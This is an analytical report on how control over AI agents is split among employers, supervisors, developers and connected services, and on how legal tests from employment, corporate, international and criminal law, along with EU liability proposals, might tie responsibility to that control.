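# Measuring operators' control over AI agents as a basis for responsibility

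## AI agents, the parties behind them, and what control means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. When an agent causes harm, people often say that whoever controlled it should pay or take the blame. But several companies and people usually influence what a single agent does, and each controls something different.

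*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on compensation law for harm by agents, uses the example request "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week." Suppose an employee types this into an agent that her employer runs for staff travel. The agent software passes the request to a language model, which plans the task by breaking it into subgoals: find out where and when the conference is, search for flights, compare fares, and pay. For each subgoal, the model issues tool calls, which are structured messages that make other software do something, such as open the employee's calendar or query a fare database. The model uses each result to choose the next step and may change the plan, for instance if the cheapest fare sells out. The final calls send the passenger's details and the payment, and the airline issues a ticket.

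The employee supplied one sentence. She did not choose where to search or decide whether a nonrefundable fare with a five-hour layover counts as the cheapest. In Yao's terms, the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between goal autonomy, which only the human user has, and solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent.

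An agent's design determines how much it can decide about how to do a task. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can work out its own steps. For example, an agent that can only search fares cannot buy the wrong ticket, even if it plans all its own steps.

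Agents can already complete every step of buying a real airline ticket. In November 2026, four companies announced a live test in which an agent searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The test was a demonstration, with no date for a public launch.

### Who can set or stop what

The model developer trains the language model, which affects how the model interprets instructions and how often it gets them wrong. The developer can also change the model or withdraw it. The maker of the agent product builds the software around the model: the tools, the memory, the standing instructions and the screens on which a person approves actions. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that agent companies largely get their models from outside suppliers,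 so the developer and the product maker are often different firms. However, one firm can fill both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser agent that asks for confirmation before certain actions and lets the user take over.

The operator runs the agent and sets its goal, permissions and supervision. In the flight example, the operator is the employer. The EU's AI Act calls this party the "deployer", but Reed and colleagues use that word for the firm in the middle that adapts a model for a particular use. The user is the person who makes the request, here the employee. A traveller who runs an agent on a personal account is both user and operator. The human supervisor, here a travel coordinator on the employer's staff, watches the agent or approves its actions.

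Although they are at the end of the chain, owners of connected services have considerable power over agents. Stoltz (2026) reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* that United Airlines has banned agents from booking flights for customers. Enforcing a ban requires some way to recognise agents, and OpenAI helps by signing its cloud browser's requests so that websites can check where they come from. Payment networks can set limits too. When Visa connected its network to ChatGPT in June 2026, it promised spending limits, required approval steps and lists of approved merchants, according to Ortutay and Sweet (2026) in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*. FinWave Japan reported that in the November test, the user approved a specific booking and price, and the payment could not go through if the transaction did not match.

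One company may fill several of these roles. Booking.com launched its own booking agent, Lola, in September 2026 (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*), so it both makes an agent and owns a service the agent uses. At the other extreme, six separate parties fill the roles, and none of them sees the whole system. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' failings but not how customers will use the models, and that users, who know their own plans, may never hear of the failings.

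### Six parts of control

"Control" covers at least six different powers over an agent:

1. setting its goal;
2. setting its permissions, meaning the tools, accounts and sums of money it can use;
3. seeing what it does;
4. understanding why it does it, well enough to spot a mistake;
5. stopping it in time;
6. undoing the result.

Now let something go wrong. The employer's rule is that the coordinator must approve any fare above $500. The agent misreads the conference dates and buys a nonrefundable $310 ticket for the wrong day. The employee set the immediate goal and had almost no other power. The other parties' shares look roughly like this:

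| Part of control | Employer (operator) | Coordinator (supervisor) | Developers of model and product | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Decides what the agent is for | None | Write standing instructions | None |
| Permissions | Chooses tools, accounts and the $500 rule | None | Decide which settings exist | Decides whether agents may book |
| Seeing | Logs, if the product keeps them | Only fares above $500 | Depends on the contract | The order, without the request behind it |
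| Understanding | Little | Little | More, but incomplete | None |
| Stopping in time | Only if someone is watching | Not this ticket | Can cut off the service, but not with this ticket in mind | Can refuse the order |
| Undoing | Can ask for a refund | Can ask for a refund | None | Can grant a refund |

Real products split control just as unevenly. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, about a product the company has since retired, told business customers that they could switch the agent off, choose which apps it reached and have websites blocked. Their compliance logs recorded the conversations but not the agent's individual actions. These customers therefore had a good deal of the second and fifth powers but much less of the third.

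Understanding is the hardest of the six to provide. A model will produce an explanation for its choice if asked, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation need not be true. A coordinator who reads "this was the cheapest suitable flight" learns little about whether the agent checked the dates.

Being able to stop an agent and being able to undo its actions can partly substitute for each other. In one of IMDA's case studies, the company Dayos sorts its support requests by how easily it can reverse a mistake. The agent handles password resets and other fully reversible jobs without an engineer, and staff audit a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve partly reversible jobs first, and the agent does not handle security changes. Ticket purchases are hard to classify in this scheme because the fare rules determine whether they can be reversed. That may be why the travel trade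 has put its checks at the payment step. PhocusWire quotes HTS, a booking-technology company whose partners want explicit human authorisation there.

### Having control and using it

The right to control is the power to direct how something happens, whether or not anyone uses it. Exercised control is direction or intervention that actually took place. The employer could have required approval for every fare, so it had the right to control the $310 purchase. It did not exercise that right because it set the approval threshold at $500.

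American employment law has long treated the right to control as enough. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), an employer need not direct how a worker does the job, so long as it has the right to do so. The IRS, the US tax agency, gives businesses the same rule in *Employee (common-law employee)* and adds that it holds even when the employer gives the worker freedom of action. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, uses similar words. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a jury instruction for US federal courts, defines an agent as someone subject to another's "control or right to control the manner and means" of the work; the other person is the principal.

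These rules concern human workers, and software is not a legal person. Still, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an operator who keeps the power to configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably has control in the legal sense.

The gap between having the right to control an agent and exercising that control is likely to widen. Visa expects most purchases by agents to need a person's approval at first. Its product chief, Jack Forestell, asked an audience to imagine giving that approval a thousand times, until the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" (reported by Ortutay and Sweet). A customer who agrees keeps her right to control the agent but stops using it. If only exercised control counts, she sheds responsibility just by agreeing. But if having the right is enough, a supervisor with four seconds to press a stop button looks as responsible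 as the company that gave her the job.

Control over one action is also different from control over the general risk. The coordinator can block a ticket that reaches her screen, but she cannot change how often the agent misreads dates. The model's developer could prevent thousands of wrong bookings through better training, but cannot stop this one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some safeguards, such as those against leaking sensitive training data, work best inside the model, but that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects it to particular tools. The operator has some of each kind of control. It can usually cancel a single run, and it also sets the approval limit for all bookings and decided to use an agent in the first place.

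### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible", like "control", has several meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) sort them using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Causal responsibility means being a cause of an outcome, and many parties can be causes of the same outcome. Moral responsibility also requires that the person could, in practice, have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the consequences. Blame further requires that the person fell short of a duty or a standard of care. Legal responsibility means liability to punishment or to pay compensation, and role responsibility refers to the duties that come with a job.

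A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Suppose the wrong ticket had cost $600 and the coordinator had approved it on a screen that showed only the price. She would be one of the causes of the purchase, but blaming her would be unfair because she could not have known that the date was wrong. Her employer might owe the airline the money whether or not she was to blame.

Three legal routes to compensation come up constantly in debates about agents.

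Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. According to Porter and colleagues, the injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from a European policy institute, gives the example of a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open. Control matters here because the owner could have closed the hatch. English lawyers expect negligence to settle much of the liability for harm caused by AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, took that view in a 2026 legal statement. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

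Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness or intent. In an example from Interface, a dog owner who took every reasonable precaution must still pay when the dog bites someone. Lawmakers and courts usually reserve strict liability for dangerous things and activities. Many legal systems also apply a form of it to defective products.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong without being at fault itself, as when an electrician's faulty wiring starts a fire and the electrician's company pays. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the payer need not have contributed to the harm. Whether vicarious liability applies to AI agents is disputed. According to Slaughter and May, the UK taskforce concluded that it does not, because an AI tool is not a person, though an employer could still be liable for an employee. Gabison and Xian, writing about American law, think that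 negligence with possible vicarious liability may suit agents better as they become more autonomous. They also say that a principal can be directly at fault for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it.

### Three views and what divides them

Interface argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to control how an agent operates. For simple agents this is mostly the user, but it is increasingly the developers as agents become more autonomous. Interface also warns that users who expect less liability when they have less control may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly.

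A second view accepts the link but requires meaningful control, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and that some human can fairly answer for what it does. Its supporters worry about people like the coordinator, who take the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Supporters also worry about responsibility gaps, which are harms for which nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed.

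The third view is that liability should not depend on control. Gabison and Xian report a long-standing argument that AI providers should be strictly liable because agents are opaque and users are badly placed to find or fix defects. They also report the providers' objection that nobody can price a risk that depends on how other people will use the product.

The second and third views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about blame and the other about who pays. A company can owe compensation for an accident that was nobody's moral fault. The first view depends the most on facts about agents. It needs a way to measure control, or at least to rank parties by it. If operators' control shrinks as agents act for longer on their own, responsibility would shrink with it or move to someone else, which is a problem for this view. The view also gives firms a reason to keep their control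 low on paper, or to hire a supervisor with only nominal control. And it has to divide responsibility when six parties each have some control, a problem that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says no legal regime has yet solved.

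## Legal tests that tie liability to control

Long before AI agents existed, judges were deciding how much control employers had over workers, parent companies over subsidiaries, governments over the rebels they armed, and commanders over their troops. In each case, the first party may have to answer for harm that the second caused directly. Judges require much more control in some of these cases than in others, and they accept different proof of it. Nobody wrote the rules with software in mind, and most of them assume that the controlled party is a person or an organisation.

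### Employers and contractors

American lawyers call an employer's liability for an employee's negligence *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". According to *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter of Open Casebook's teaching materials, the injured person has to show that the worker was negligent, that the worker was the employer's "servant" (the old legal word for an employee), and that the negligent act fell within the scope of the job.

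Most of the argument is about who counts as a servant. American courts often start from the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, sums up the case law. Under the *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958), a master is someone who controls the worker's physical conduct on the job or has the right to. Section 220 lists ten matters for a court to consider:

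1. how much control the agreement gives the hirer over the details of the work;
2. whether the worker has a distinct occupation or business;
3. whether people in the area usually do such work under direction or as unsupervised specialists;
4. how much skill the work takes;
5. who supplies the tools and the place of work;
6. how long the job lasts;
7. whether the hirer pays by time or by the job;
8. whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business;
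9. whether the two sides believe they are master and servant;
10. whether the hirer is in business at all.

The list doesn't assign weights to its factors. A federal appeals court, in an opinion available on the legal website Justia, called the test flexible and the degree of control its essential element. A judge decides the question if the answer is clear, and otherwise a jury does. Open Casebook's example of a clear answer is a shop with a clerk and a visiting electrician. The owner sets the clerk's hours and tells him how to do the job. The electrician sets his own fees, brings his own tools and fixes the lights as he sees fit, so he is an independent contractor.

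The Institute kept the core of this test in section 7.07 of its 2006 Restatement (Third), which defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work.

In *Miller v. McDonald's*, a 1997 Oregon case, a customer sued after biting into a sapphire in a Big Mac. A franchisee called 3K owned the restaurant, but the franchise agreement required 3K to follow McDonald's methods of handling and preparing food, and McDonald's sent inspectors and could end the franchise. The appeals court held that a jury could find that 3K was McDonald's agent, because McDonald's had a right to control the part of the business that caused the injury.

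Hirers of independent contractors usually escape liability. The common justification is that someone who does not direct the work is badly placed to make it safer, while the contractor can take precautions, buy insurance and put the cost into the price. American courts recognise several exceptions:

- **Careless selection.** The hirer should have known that the contractor was unfit for the job.
- **Retained control.** The hirer kept control over part of the work and used it carelessly.
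- **Duties the hirer cannot hand over.** A shop owner, for example, has to keep the shop safe for customers, whoever does the repairs.
- **Unusually dangerous work.** Blasting is the standard example.

A hirer can be liable for blasting damage even if it left every detail to the contractor. Under the retained-control exception, however, liability depends on the hirer's control over the work, which can be hard to prove. In an Alaska case on FindLaw, someone hurt at a training academy sued PPCT, whose training formed part of the course, and argued that the company had retained control over the instructors. The trial court ruled that the instructors were neither PPCT's employees nor contractors over whom it had retained control.

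Even a true employee can act outside the job. The classic English case is *Joel v. Morison* (1834), in which a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian. The master said the cart had no reason to be in that part of London. Baron Parke told the jury that a master is still liable if the servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is "on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian.

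Lawyers still use the phrase "frolic and detour" when asking whether an employee has strayed outside the scope of employment. Under section 228 of the older Restatement, conduct is within that scope if it is the kind of work the employee was hired for, happens roughly within the permitted time and place, and serves the employer at least in part. Disobedience alone does not put an act outside the scope. For acts that nobody authorised, section 229 adds further considerations, such as whether the employer had reason to expect the act or supplied the instrument that did the harm, and how far the employee strayed from the normal way of doing the job.

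These rules could cover an AI agent directly only if the agent could itself be negligent, because they make the employer liable for the employee's wrong. The agent would also have to agree to the relationship. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises only when the agent consents to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Gabison and Xian argue that current AI agents cannot form an authentic relationship of this kind. The Institute's 2006 commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody expected.

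If a legislature removed those two obstacles, an operator would easily pass much of the control test, since it can change an agent's instructions and permissions at any time. But the ten factors would not all support the same conclusion. In the flight example, the employer supplies the accounts and the money, but the product maker supplies the software, runs it for many customers at once and charges a fee, which looks more like the electrician than the clerk. The ninth factor makes no sense for software, because software has no belief about whether it is a servant.

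Frolics would be harder still. The agent that bought a $310 ticket for the wrong day was doing its assigned job badly, so the employer would be liable. If it had sold the company's frequent-flyer points to pay for an upgrade, a court would have to decide whether it was still serving the employer, and "purpose" is an awkward idea to apply to a program. Yao proposes comparing a frolic to an agent changing its subgoals without checking with the user.

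### Parent companies and subsidiaries

A parent company is not normally liable for what its subsidiary does. Courts can set this rule aside ("pierce the corporate veil") when someone misuses the subsidiary for a purpose such as fraud. *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) dealt with a parent's liability for its own conduct.

In 1965 the food company CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, created a subsidiary to buy a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. The plant dumped hazardous waste both before and after the purchase. CPC sold the business in 1972, and the next owner went bankrupt in 1977. Michigan officials then found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums in ground soaked with chemicals. The subsidiary was defunct by the time the federal government sued in 1989 under CERCLA, a 1980 law that makes anyone who "operates" a polluting facility pay for the clean-up but does not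 usefully define "operate". The court's opinion in the case is on FindLaw.

The trial judge held CPC liable because it had chosen the subsidiary's board, filled its executive posts with CPC officials and taken an active part in its business. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach, holding that the question was whether CPC operated the plant, not whether it controlled the company that owned it. To be an operator, CPC had to manage, direct or conduct operations specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about environmental compliance. An operator did not have to own the plant, so even a saboteur who broke in and released poison would count as one.

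The justices also distinguished ordinary supervision from running the plant. A parent may monitor performance, supervise budgets and set general policies without becoming an operator. When the same person is an officer of both companies, courts presume that the officer is acting for the subsidiary while doing its business. But G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of environmental affairs, had no post at the subsidiary and had issued directives on how it should respond to regulators. The justices said this could make CPC an operator and sent the case back for a closer look at his actions.

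Detailed control of a business may therefore not be enough for liability if it does not extend to the source of the harm. Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020), a law firm's newsletter, describes a later case about waste from a chromium plant. The US government had regulated the production and controlled the distribution of chromium, a critical material in the Second World War. The appeals court applied *Bestfoods* and held that the government had not operated the plant, because it had not directed the handling of the waste.

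*Bestfoods* would apply to AI agents more easily than the employment test, because it concerns control of a chemical plant rather than a person. A legislature would first have to make operators of agents liable, as CERCLA does for operators of plants. A court would then ask which company directed the activity that caused the harm. An employer that chose an AI travel agent and approved its budget resembles CPC as a shareholder. If the employer's travel manager had switched off the step in which the agent confirms dates, the employer would be more like CPC acting through Williams.

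English courts can hold parent companies liable through negligence law. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,826 people from poor farming communities in Zambia alleged that a copper mine had been poisoning their water since 2005. The mine belonged to KCM, a Zambian company whose ultimate parent was the British company Vedanta. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)* (2019), the appeal was about whether an English court could hear the case. The judges had to decide only whether the claim against Vedanta was arguable, and they held that it was.

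Owning a subsidiary gives a parent company the opportunity to control it but does not require it to. *Case Comment* (Sheridan, Burgess and Swithinbank, 2019) quotes Lord Briggs's statement that a parent's duty of care depends on how far it actually used that opportunity, whether by running the relevant operations itself or by overseeing and advising the managers who did. Vedanta, the parent in the case, had argued that a parent could never owe a duty of care just because it issued policies for the whole group. Lord Briggs refused to lay down such a rule, because group guidelines might contain a systematic mistake that harms people when a subsidiary follows them, and because a parent might train staff in a policy and enforce it.

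Lord Briggs added that a parent might also owe a duty if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries but does not. *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019) treats this passage as crucial because it covers omissions as well as statements. Vedanta's own publications described how it set environmental standards for the mine and put them into practice, and the judges thought these documents were enough to make the claim arguable. The courts never made a final ruling on Vedanta's liability because the companies settled with more than 2,500 villagers, according to a press release from the claimants' lawyers posted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

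In November 2025, an English court held a British parent company liable for an overseas subsidiary for the first time, according to Sidley's *English High Court Finds BHP Liable* (2025). The claims, worth about £36 billion, arose from the 2015 collapse of the Fundão dam in Brazil. The judge found the mining company BHP negligent and also strictly liable as a "polluter". The strict liability also rested on control. Linklaters' *English High Court rules in claimants' favour in Brazilian dam liability judgment* explains that BHP and its partner Vale were together the controlling shareholder and "directing mind" of the company that ran the dam. But the judge was applying Brazilian law, so the case does not show that English law would impose strict liability for the same control.

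The reasoning in *Vedanta* could apply even if an AI agent is not a legal person, because the duty belongs to the company. Someone other than the agent's immediate operator would have to supervise, advise on or take over the agent's operation, or publicly claim to do so. A developer that publicly claimed to monitor its customers' agents for suspicious payments might qualify, even if it did no monitoring. The injured person would still have to prove the other elements of negligence, including that the harm was foreseeable.

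### States and armed groups

In international law, a state is responsible for what its officials do, even when they disobey orders. Rebels and militias are not officials, so a court has to decide whether a state that pays and arms them controls them enough to be responsible for their acts. Two international courts have given different answers.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, applied a control test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). In the early 1980s, the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Nicaragua accused the contras of kidnapping, torture and murder, and argued that these should count as acts of the United States. The judges found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force, and that the contras had planned a number of operations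 at least in close collaboration with American advisers. A former contra leader testified that the CIA had chosen or approved the group's political leadership and general staff.

None of this was enough, because the judges separated the potential for control from its use. At one stage the contras could not have carried out their most important operations without American support, which gave the United States considerable leverage. But threatening to cut off aid is different from directing an attack. Nicaragua pointed out that every contra offensive had followed new American funding. The judges replied that an offensive might have to wait for funds without the funders having planned it. The contras had also kept fighting after military aid stopped in October 1984.

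To make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the military or paramilitary operations in which those abuses took place. The judges held that Nicaragua had not shown this. A smaller group of Latin American operatives, whom the CIA called "unilaterally controlled Latino assets", had carried out tasks such as mining Nicaragua's ports. Their acts counted as American acts because American personnel had paid, instructed and supervised them. The United States was also responsible for its own conduct in helping the contras.

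Thirteen years later, a UN court for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia rejected this test. Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb accused of atrocities against Muslims and Croats in 1992. Some of the charges, for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, applied only in an international war, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, the neighbouring state then made up of Serbia and Montenegro. The trial judges applied the effective control test and acquitted Tadić of those charges.

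The appeal judges reversed the acquittal. They held that a state is responsible for an organised armed group if it has "overall control" of it (ICTY, 1999). Supplying money and weapons is not enough; the state must also coordinate the group's military activity or help to plan it. It does not have to order the particular crime, choose the targets or plan every operation. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* records the finding that the Bosnian Serb army had acted under Yugoslavia's overall control.

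The appeal judges gave two reasons for dropping the effective control test. First, states could otherwise escape responsibility by having private groups commit unlawful acts and avoiding specific instructions. Second, courts had often held states responsible on less evidence. In one case, members of Iran's revolutionary guards had forced Americans out of their home and held them in a hotel for three days. The tribunal held Iran responsible without looking for evidence that the guards had been ordered to do this.

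The judges kept a stricter rule for individuals and loosely organised crowds, under which the state must have given specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards. An organised group has a chain of command and its members normally follow its rules, so control over the leaders extends to the members. A lone individual has no such structure and may act unpredictably.

In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled on the actions of the Bosnian Serb army in a genocide case that Bosnia had brought against Serbia in 1993. The court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) describes considerable Serbian military and financial support for the Bosnian Serbs, and the judges thought that withdrawing it would have greatly limited what they could do. The judges also found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, killing more than 7,000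 Muslim men. Under an overall control test, Bosnia would have had a strong case for attributing the massacre to Serbia. The judges applied an effective control test instead and found no proof that Serbia had directed the massacre or given instructions for it.

The International Court of Justice responded to *Tadić* that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but not whether a state is responsible for a crime. The court reasoned that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and that overall control stretches the link between the state and the crime too far. In a dissent (International Court of Justice, 2007), one judge argued that overall control is the better test when the state and the armed group share the criminal aim.

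The two courts considered different years and different questions, and the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence. Even so, the choice of test explains most of the difference between their conclusions. The army counts as acting for Yugoslavia if help with general planning is enough, but not if Yugoslavia must control the operation in question.

The International Court of Justice still held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, according to a 2007 press release for *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*. This duty grows with a state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime, and Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs. However, the judges awarded no money because Bosnia had not proved that Serbian action would have averted the massacre.

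Either control test would apply to an AI agent only if the agent counted as a separate actor. Software that a government's own officials run is more naturally part of the government's equipment. The disagreement between the tests still matters a good deal as an analogy for private operators. The employer in the flight example chose the agent's purpose, tools and spending rule, but nobody there told it to buy a ticket for the wrong day. The purchase would be the employer's act under the overall control test but not under the effective control test, which would also exclude most of what an agent does between receiving its instructions and producing its result. The reasoning in *Tadić* also suggests that the looser test, overall control, should apply only if the agent follows standing instructions about as reliably as a soldier follows a chain of command.

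### Military commanders

Criminal courts use "effective control" in another sense. Military commanders have it if they are actually able to prevent crimes or punish them, whether or not they directed the operation. A commander who ordered the crime would already be guilty for giving the order.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, can make a commander guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control. He must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to stop them or report them for prosecution. The crimes must also result from his failure to control the forces properly. The knowledge requirement is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or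 consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

The leading case concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own army. In 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president fight off a coup, and the troops murdered, raped and looted. Bemba stayed mostly in Congo. In 2016 the trial judges found that he had effective control of the troops, knew about the crimes and did too little, and they sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

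The appeal judges acquitted Bemba in 2018 by three votes to two. They held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of investigating crimes by troops in another country, and that a commander does not have to take every measure that looks possible in hindsight. Bemba was still the troops' commander, but his distance from them limited the measures the court could reasonably expect him to take.

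Article 28 could apply to an AI agent only if the agent were capable of committing a crime and belonged to someone's forces or staff, and the International Criminal Court tries only human beings. Its structure, which ties liability to power, information and a failure to act, is easier to borrow than its text. Suppose an operator's monthly reports showed that its agent kept sending patients the wrong dosage instructions, and the manager in charge left it running. That manager had both the information and the power to stop the agent. The travel coordinator in the flight example had neither when the agent bought the $310 ticket, because she saw only fares above $500.

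### Control as a threshold

The tests differ in four main ways.

| Test | Right or exercise? | General or specific? | Knowledge needed? | All-or-nothing or graded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: manner and means | The right is enough | General: how the worker does the job | No | All-or-nothing, after weighing ten factors |
| Companies: *Bestfoods* | Exercise | Specific: operations related to pollution | No | All-or-nothing, but judges can divide the cost later |
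| Companies: *Vedanta* | Exercise, or a public claim to supervise | Specific: the operations that caused the harm | The harm must be foreseeable | All-or-nothing as to whether a duty exists |
| States: effective control | Exercise | Specific: the operation in question | No separate requirement | All-or-nothing |
| States: overall control | Exercise | General: organising or planning the group's activity | No separate requirement | All-or-nothing |
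| Commanders: article 28 | The real ability to prevent or punish | General control over the troops, then failure over particular crimes | Yes | Guilty or not guilty, though sentences vary |

Almost all of these tests use control as a threshold and do not scale liability in proportion to it. Suppose a delivery driver causes a $100,000 injury and the ten factors are finely balanced. If the jury decides that the driver was an employee, the company owes the full $100,000, just as it would if it had dictated every turn of the route. If the jury decides that the driver was a contractor, the company owes nothing unless one of the exceptions applies.

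This makes the tests a poor model for anyone who wants each party's share of responsibility to match its share of control. One practical advantage is that a court needs to know only which side of the line a company is on. But companies near the line have a lot to gain from moving slightly across it.

The clearest exception is in the law behind *Bestfoods*. Once a court has decided which companies must pay for a clean-up, they can ask it to divide the cost among them. American judges often use the Gore factors, a list named after Al Gore, who proposed it in Congress in 1980. It includes how much waste each company contributed, how toxic the waste was, how far the company was involved in handling it and how much care it took. Involvement is close to what other courts call exercised control, and a company that was more involved can be given a larger share. The judge sets the percentages without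 a formula. Congress left the courts to decide which factors are fair to use in each case.

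## The view that responsibility should follow control

Supporters of this view argue mainly on economic grounds that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost, because that party will then take every precaution that costs less than the harm. Gabison and Xian trace this idea to a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed.

Suppose the employer's AI agent buys 100 tickets a year for the wrong day at $310 each, a loss of $31,000. Asking travellers to confirm their dates would cost $4,000 a year in staff time and prevent 80 of the mistakes, saving $24,800. The employer will add that step if it bears the loss, but it has little reason to if the travellers bear it, and the travellers cannot change the agent's settings themselves.

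The party closest to the mistake is not always the one that can prevent it most cheaply. If the product maker could fix the date problem for $500,000 and had 1,000 similar customers, the fix would cost $500 per customer, once. Under the economic argument, the product maker would then bear the loss. This fits the control view only if "control" means power over the general risk of wrong bookings rather than over one booking. The argument for making AI providers strictly liable, which Gabison and Xian also report, relies on the same theory.

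Another argument for this view is fairness. People don't blame a bus passenger for the driver's speeding, but they may blame the company that set an impossible timetable, because the company could have changed it.

Finally, under a rule based on control, liability shifts as products change, without the legislature having to amend the rule. If a product maker removes the customer's option to require approval, the maker takes on more of the liability. A rule that always holds the user liable becomes unfair once the user has little control over the agent. Interface adds that a control-based rule would encourage developers to build approval steps and emergency stops, since they would face more liability for agents that users cannot control.

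### Frontend and backend operators

The European Union has produced the most detailed plan for such legislation. In November 2019, a European Commission expert group published a report on liability for AI and other new digital technologies. The group recommended strict liability for technologies that operate outside private spaces and can typically cause significant harm. The person liable would be the "operator", defined as whoever controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it.

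The experts treated control as a matter of degree, ranging from merely switching a machine on to determining its results. They distinguished a frontend operator, who mainly decides to use the technology and benefits from it, from a backend operator, who continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. If a technology had both, strict liability would fall on the one with more control over the risk. The experts expected this to be the backend operator more often as systems became more autonomous, because a company that keeps updating the software may affect the risk more than the person who starts the system.

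This plan had the same weakness as the legal tests that use control as a threshold, because a company with slightly more than half the control would bear all the strict liability. The European Parliament proposed a different approach in a resolution of 20 October 2020, which asked the Commission for a new law and included a draft. The draft defined control as any action by an operator that influences how an AI system operates, and so how far it exposes other people to risk. Such an action could determine the system's inputs or results, or change specific functions within it.

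Under the draft, operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they could show that they had taken proper care, for example by choosing a suitable system, monitoring it and installing updates. Neither group could escape liability by saying the system had acted autonomously.

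Under the draft, anyone injured could recover full compensation from any of the operators. The operator that paid could then recover part of the money from the others, in proportion to how much control each had over the risk.

Suppose a shop's delivery robot injures a pedestrian, who is owed €100,000. A software company continuously updates the robot's navigation and so counts as its backend operator. The pedestrian can collect the whole sum from the shop. If a court then finds that the shop had 30% of the control and the software company 70%, the shop can recover €70,000 from the software company. The pedestrian never has to prove how much control each had, so a dispute over percentages does not delay the compensation.

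The draft did not explain how a judge should arrive at 30%. Its definition of control also covered only actions. On a literal reading, an operator that could have stopped the robot but did nothing exercised no control at that moment, although it may have exercised some earlier by setting the robot's route.

Instead of adopting this plan, the Commission proposed a much narrower AI Liability Directive in September 2022, with no strict liability and no division between frontend and backend operators. Injured people would still have had to show that someone was at fault. To help them prove their case, the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because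 it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

So no court has tried to divide compensation under Parliament's rule. The EU did revise its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that the new version covers software and treats AI providers as manufacturers. The directive applies only if the product was defective, so it would not help someone harmed because an operator gave foolish permissions to an agent that was not defective.

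### Proposals for AI agents

The European plans were written for AI systems in general. A brief from Interface, by Soder, Smakman and colleagues, proposes a five-level scale of autonomy for agents. An agent's level depends on how broad its functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. The brief would shift liability to developers at the higher levels, an idea borrowed from British law on self-driving vehicles.

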